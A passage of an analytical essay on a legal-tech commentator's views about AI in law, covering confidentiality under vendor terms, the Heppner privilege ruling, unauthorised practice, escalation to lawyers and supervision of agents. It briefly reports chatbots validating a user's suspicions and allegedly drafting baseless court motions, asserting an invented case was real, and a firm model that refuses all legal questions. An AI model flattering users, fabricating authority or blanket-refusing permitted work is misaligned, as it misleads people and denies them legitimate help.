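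Under this scheme, managers would be responsible for most of Mack's policies, training and audits, and her argument about contracts would come under the guideline on vendors. She addresses her steps to "legal teams" as a whole, so they don't settle who must do what. If something goes wrong with a vendor whose terms the whole team was responsible for checking, it is quite likely that nobody read them.

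Katz (2026), in *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers*, quotes the association as hoping to prevent unauthorised legal practice, keep legal decisions "in human hands" and reduce bias. The aims it emphasised did not include client confidentiality.

### United States v. Heppner

A criminal case provides the best support for Mack's view that terms of service determine what happens to information. In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in Manhattan, ruled that prosecutors could read a defendant's exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. He believed no US court had faced the question before.

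The case was about attorney-client privilege, which is narrower than the duty of confidentiality. The privilege protects certain communications between client and lawyer even when a court or prosecutor demands them.

*United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026) concerns a company executive whom prosecutors accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After Heppner learned that he was a target, he used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. His lawyers had not suggested this, but he later shared the reports with them and said that he had put in some information he had learned from them. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home.

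Privilege protects communications between client and lawyer that are made for the purpose of legal advice and are both intended to be confidential and kept so. Rakoff found at least two of these elements missing. He held that the claim failed on the sole ground that Claude is not a lawyer. The exchanges were not confidential either, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect users' prompts and Claude's answers, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. He thought the purpose of the exchanges was a closer question. If counsel had told Heppner to use Claude, it "might arguably" have worked like a professional acting as the lawyer's agent, whose communications with the client privilege can cover.

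The documents did not become privileged when Heppner later gave them to his lawyers. If anything he typed in had been privileged, he gave up that protection by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic.

Rakoff also rejected a claim under the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation by a lawyer or at a lawyer's request. He held that the documents never had this protection, because Heppner wrote them on his own initiative and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy. A summary by the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association, a lawyers' group in northern New York, instead describes Heppner as having waived the protection.

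So the terms mattered, as Mack would expect. But better terms would probably not have changed the outcome for Heppner, because the first ground of the ruling did not depend on them.

The order does not address the draft supply agreement, where lawyers choose the tool and the vendor's terms may bar training. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* suggests that courts may treat business products with confidentiality assurances differently. Rakoff's remark about directed use supports this, but he did not have to rule on it. His decision doesn't bind other judges, and he declined to follow an earlier Manhattan ruling that took a broader view of work product. A week before *Heppner*, another court protected AI-assisted work product in *Warner v. Gilbarco*.

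The ruling also exposes a gap in Mack's 2024 steps. She advises training the legal team and being open about what lawyers do with clients' data, but in *Heppner* the client used the chatbot. An in-house lawyer could follow all six steps and still discover that a sales director had asked a public chatbot how to answer a threatened lawsuit. Employees need to hear, before a dispute starts, that they should call the legal department first and use AI on the matter only if a lawyer asks them to.

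## Which decisions does Mack think must stay with a lawyer?

Since early 2024 Mack has held that software may inform and assist, but lawyers should make the legal decisions. She has been less consistent about where assistance ends. In 2024 she told software companies not to give advice on anyone's particular situation, but in 2025 she asked whether that limit should exist at all. In August 2026 she proposed that AI systems should detect when a question needs a person.

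### Unlicensed advice

Mack first set out what legal software should leave to lawyers in her advice to companies that sell it to the public. These companies risk the unauthorised practice of law, or giving legal advice or services without a licence. She proposed five safeguards in *Unauthorized Practice Of Law Risk Mitigation Strategies For Legal Tech Entrepreneurs* (Above the Law, 2024). Companies should put plain disclaimers where users will see them, and have users agree that the software does not give legal advice. Lawyers should help design the product, and legal experts should audit it regularly. The software should avoid "drafting specific legal documents or offering opinions on particular legal matters".

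Her follow-up in Above the Law, *Beyond Basics*, added that companies should use the product to teach users what it cannot do and why some problems need a lawyer. Companies should also monitor how people use it. If users are treating its output as legal advice, the company should immediately clarify the limits, improve the explanations or change the feature. She also recommended transparent pricing and early contact with regulators.

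Monitoring is probably the most valuable of these safeguards, because it deals with what users do after they click past the disclaimer. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* describes a case where it might have helped. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024, then came to believe that her lawyer had misled her. She uploaded his correspondence to ChatGPT, which supported her suspicion. She fired him, tried to reopen the case and filed dozens of motions that courts found had no legitimate purpose. In March 2026 the insurer, Nippon Life, sued OpenAI for $10.3 million. Its complaint alleges that ChatGPT drafted the motion to reopen, according to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree*. A disclaimer would probably not have stopped her. A company following Mack's advice might have noticed a user without a lawyer preparing court filings, though only by looking at private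 conversations about a legal dispute.

Mack states the general principle in two other 2024 columns for Above the Law. In *The Ethics Of Legal Software*, she asked developers to be open about their tools' data and limitations, to reduce bias and to avoid widening the gap between people who can and can't afford good legal help. She also asked whether they were moving towards "replacing human judgment with algorithmic decision-making". She was firmer in *The Future Of Legal Software*, published that March, where she wrote that lawyers' work requires "judgment, empathy, and ethical considerations that software cannot replicate". She gave no evidence that software cannot replicate these, and no example of a decision that only a lawyer could make. She did ask for clearer guidelines on unauthorised practice, so she evidently thought the existing line was unclear.

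By May 2025 she was more relaxed. *Navigating The Fine Line* (2025), published in Above the Law, is her write-up of a conversation with Erin Levine, founder of the online service Hello Divorce, and Quinten Steenhuis of Lemma Legal. Mack concluded that the definition of practising law was "outdated and increasingly irrelevant in a tech-driven world". Levine's company tells users what percentage of people in their situation chose an option, and Mack recommended this as a way to help people without giving them legal advice. But Hello Divorce also simplifies filing for divorce, which is hard to do without preparing documents for a particular case. Mack still wanted legal professionals to supervise the tools.

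Mack's own ventures give AI a larger role than her 2024 columns suggest. According to her CodeX profile, her AI mediator, Virtual Gabby, helps separated parents develop parenting plans. A mediator doesn't advise either side, so this is not necessarily the practice of law. Still, a plan for where particular children will live is much more specific than general legal information.

### The 2026 columns on judgment

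In August 2026 Mack built three Above the Law columns around other lawyers' views. The headlines credit Dharshi Harindra with the idea that AI exposes judgment and does not replace it, Cherryn-Paige Bissett with the idea that AI has "repriced" judgment, and Matthew Thomas with the idea that nobody can automate good legal judgment. Mack calls Harindra and Thomas "right" but only reports what Bissett "says". According to the summary lines under the headlines, in-house lawyers should not try to compete with AI on how fast they work or redline (mark up changes to a contract).

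The three ideas are quite different. Bissett's is about economics. Cheap drafting changes what clients will pay for everything else, so his idea could be true even if software had some judgment. Harindra presumably means that poor judgment becomes easier to spot once the routine work is quick. Only Thomas claims there is a limit to what software can do, and that claim is by far the hardest to defend as the models improve.

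Runyon (2026), in *How AI is hollowing out the legal profession's judgment pipeline*, reports that Mack distinguishes legal judgment from business judgment. Legal judgment is the ability to reason well about the law. Business judgment is the ability to turn that reasoning into advice a colleague can act on, by setting priorities and explaining trade-offs and consequences. For example, a lawyer with only legal judgment can tell a sales director that a liability clause is risky, while one who also has business judgment can help decide whether the clause is worth losing the deal over.

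This is good career advice for in-house counsel but a weak reason to reserve decisions for lawyers. No licence certifies business judgment, and an experienced contracts manager may have more of it than the company's lawyer.

### Is "judgment" clear enough to guide delegation?

Runyon writes that the profession has no agreed definition of legal judgment, and this causes trouble in her own article. It lists pattern recognition among the tasks at which AI excels, following Kevin Lee of the Institute for AI & Democratic Governance, who separates processing work from work that needs independent judgment. Later it lists pattern recognition as a component of legal judgment, alongside others such as weighing sources, reasoning under uncertainty and making ethical choices under pressure. A lawyer deciding what to hand over to software would have to consider each component separately, since software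 may do well at some and badly at others.

A post on the Substack benrinker questions the distinction, arguing that lawyers and generative AI both find useful patterns in existing language and adapt them to a new task, even though a brain and a language model do this very differently. That is a fair objection to treating judgment as something lawyers have and software by definition lacks, but it doesn't show that the software adapts those patterns well.

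*Designed to Agree* gives a more precise test, which its author first proposed in 2012. Software crosses the line when it moves from comparative information to a legal conclusion tailored to the user's situation. Hello Divorce's percentages are permitted under this test, but only just. The test suits products for the public better than it suits Mack's readers, because nearly every useful answer inside a legal department is tailored to the company's situation, and a lawyer is there to check it.

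### The escalation layer

Mack's most promising idea is escalation, which means passing a question from an AI system to a human lawyer. According to the summary of "Legal AI Needs An Escalation Layer", also from August 2026, the profession has focused on teaching AI to answer, and "the next phase requires teaching it when an answer is not enough". This improves on her 2024 columns, which set limits for a whole product, because it sorts individual questions.

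A working system needs triggers, recipients and records, and the summary specifies none of them. In a contracts department, the trigger might be an uncapped liability clause or a threat of litigation. The recipient would be a named lawyer with time to reply, and the record would show what information the system had received and why it stopped.

Josef's *Megan Ma on how “useful” legal AI starts with intelligent UX*, a legal software company's recap of an interview, describes an idea similar to Mack's, called "intelligent escalation". Ma, who directs liftlab at Stanford Law School, compares legal AI to self-driving cars. Once developers realised that a perfect car was out of reach, she says, they looked at how to build the best alarm system. Some products already include a version of this. According to Activant Capital, an investment firm, Anthropic's Claude for Legal has lawyers define their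 escalation pathways during set-up.

Rules that lawyers write in advance are the easiest limits to place on a model. The Law Gazette describes a law firm's own model, AGPT, which declines legal questions and sends users to the firm's research page. This rule works even if the model can't detect its own errors. However, it also blocks easy legal questions and may miss a hard one within a routine drafting request.

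Confident errors are harder to catch because a model's word probabilities don't measure whether a legal conclusion is correct. A fluent mistake may show no sign of uncertainty. In *Mata*, ChatGPT generated text assuring Schwartz that a case it had invented was real.

Asking a model to look for its own mistakes can cause the opposite problem. In *Hallucinated scepticism*, Guttenbeil (2026) reports that when he asked AI to tear apart his strongest documents, it made up weak points almost every time. This is one lawyer's experience, and he had asked for an attack. But a system that used this kind of self-criticism to decide what to escalate would send lawyers a lot of sound work to recheck.

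One accuracy figure is not enough to judge whether a system escalates well. Suppose a legal department's system receives 1,000 questions a month, of which 50 need a lawyer. It escalates 90% of those 50 and 10% of the rest. The lawyers receive 140 questions, 95 of which don't need them, and never see five that do. The system sorts 90% of the questions correctly, but a system that never escalated anything would sort 95% correctly. Before buying such a product, a legal team should ask for the rates of both missed and unnecessary escalations, preferably measured on its own questions.

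Outside checks can help because they don't rely on the model's confidence. The Princeton citation test suggests that a system with access to legal databases could reliably escalate a missing case. It would be less dependable at spotting a misreading of a real case, where a lawyer's judgment matters more.

### Supervising agents

AI agents make escalation harder because they carry out work in several steps and choose some of those steps themselves. Meyers, chief executive of the law firm Akerman, and Adler, who directs its AI governance, argue in *Who supervises the system?* (2026) that lawyers can no longer supervise AI just by asking a question and checking the answer. Systems now entering practice take in a matter, research it and draft motions, so the lawyer is supervising "a system of delegated decisions".

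Meyers and Adler think the Model Rules anticipated only part of this. In 2012 the ABA changed nonlawyer "assistants" to nonlawyer "assistance" in the title of Rule 5.3, and the rule's comments came to cover services that use technology. But the rules do not directly address an agent's autonomy. An agent has "no license to lose or judgment to train", as they put it, so two of the usual ways to keep a junior lawyer careful are missing.

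Mistakes can also enter between steps. *The Real Legal AI Risk Is in the Handoffs* (2026) gives the example of an automated system that classifies a contract request, chooses a template, suggests wording, drafts the contract and routes it onward. The post compares this to moving a patient from surgery to intensive care, when information can get lost. If the system labels a request as a routine renewal when the customer also wanted to change who owns the data, the lawyer at the end receives a renewal with nothing obviously wrong. An escalation rule about data ownership won't help if the system dropped that detail at the first step, so the lawyer needs to see the original request as well as the draft.

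One person can't check everything that a large group of agents does. If 20 agents each handle 30 requests a day and make five choices on each, they make 3,000 choices a day. Reviewing them at a minute each would take 50 hours. The reviewer could instead read 60 of the 600 finished requests. If 1% of the 600 contained a serious error, about five of those would go out unreviewed each day, and the sample would more likely than not include none of them.

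Sampling is therefore reasonable for work where a rare mistake is tolerable. For other work, a lawyer can supervise meaningfully by deciding in advance what the agents may do alone and by personally approving steps that are hard to reverse, such as filing a document in court, accepting a settlement or giving up a legal right. A list of such steps would help Mack's readers more than another column about the value of judgment.

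The supply of good reviewers may also shrink. In *The training crisis*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins argue that AI is taking over the work that has trained junior lawyers. Lorie Almon, who chairs the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, told Runyon's readers that nobody has proved which parts of that training produce judgment. Firms may therefore be removing the important parts without knowing it.

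### The case for delegating more

The practical case for delegating more to AI starts from what legal help people can get. In *From UPL to consumer protection, a framework for tech-enabled legal services*, Markovich (2026) argues that rules on unauthorised practice make sense for people who represent others in court but fit software badly. She wants regulators to protect consumers from harm and widen access to legal help instead of deciding who may provide it. An article from Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI, similarly objects to bar associations restricting AI tools before anyone has shown harm. The Nippon lawsuit alleges such harm, but one disputed case is little evidence of how often AI helps people who would otherwise have had no advice.

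Requiring a lawyer everywhere also limits the savings. If a lawyer has to read every document, cheaper drafting cannot bring the cost below that of the lawyer's reading. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan name human involvement as one of three bottlenecks, along with regulation and the adversarial nature of legal work. Curl and Narayanan discussed the report on a Lawfare podcast, *Why AI Won't Revolutionize Law (At Least Not Yet)* (Rozenshtein, Curl and colleagues, 2026).

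The most ambitious argument is for delegating judgment itself. Downes (2026), in *I would rather be judged by a robot*, summarises Zoe McCallum's case that an AI judge would know the law completely and would not let the time of day affect its rulings. Downes agrees that people are far more biased than AI, but cautions that they sense many more of the circumstances behind someone's actions than they can put into words, which he attributes to the brain's 86 billion neurons. The number of neurons is poor evidence about whether a person or an AI would decide a contract dispute better. If AI does turn out to be the fairer and more accurate judge, Mack's 2024 claim that software cannot replicate judgment will be a weak reason to keep such decisions with people.

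Many lawyers share her conclusion. A New York City Bar committee found that AI "cannot substitute for professional legal judgment" and wanted a national framework for AI built into the Model Rules (Law360, *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*). Google's general counsel, Halimah DeLaine Prado, believes that AI should not replace human lawyers (Fried, 2026, *Google's general counsel says AI can't replace human judgment*). But lawyers have a stake in the answer, so their agreement is not strong evidence.

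Accountability is a better reason to keep a lawyer. National Law Review's *Attorney Accountability Is the Missing Layer in Legal AI* (2026) argues that licensing protects clients by leaving legal judgment to people who are identifiable, regulated and responsible for their work. This would hold even if AI made fewer mistakes than lawyers. A lawyer can answer for a system without reading every routine contract, after measuring its errors and setting its limits. But the lawyer must have enough time and information to step in, because otherwise the profession is only supplying someone to blame.

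Some clients already divide the work this way. Robert Castro, a Florida homeowner described in the newsletter The Brainyacts, used ChatGPT to price and market his house and draft the sale documents, but hired a lawyer to review the contracts. He sold the house in five days for $955,000 and saved an estimated $15,000 in estate agents' commission.
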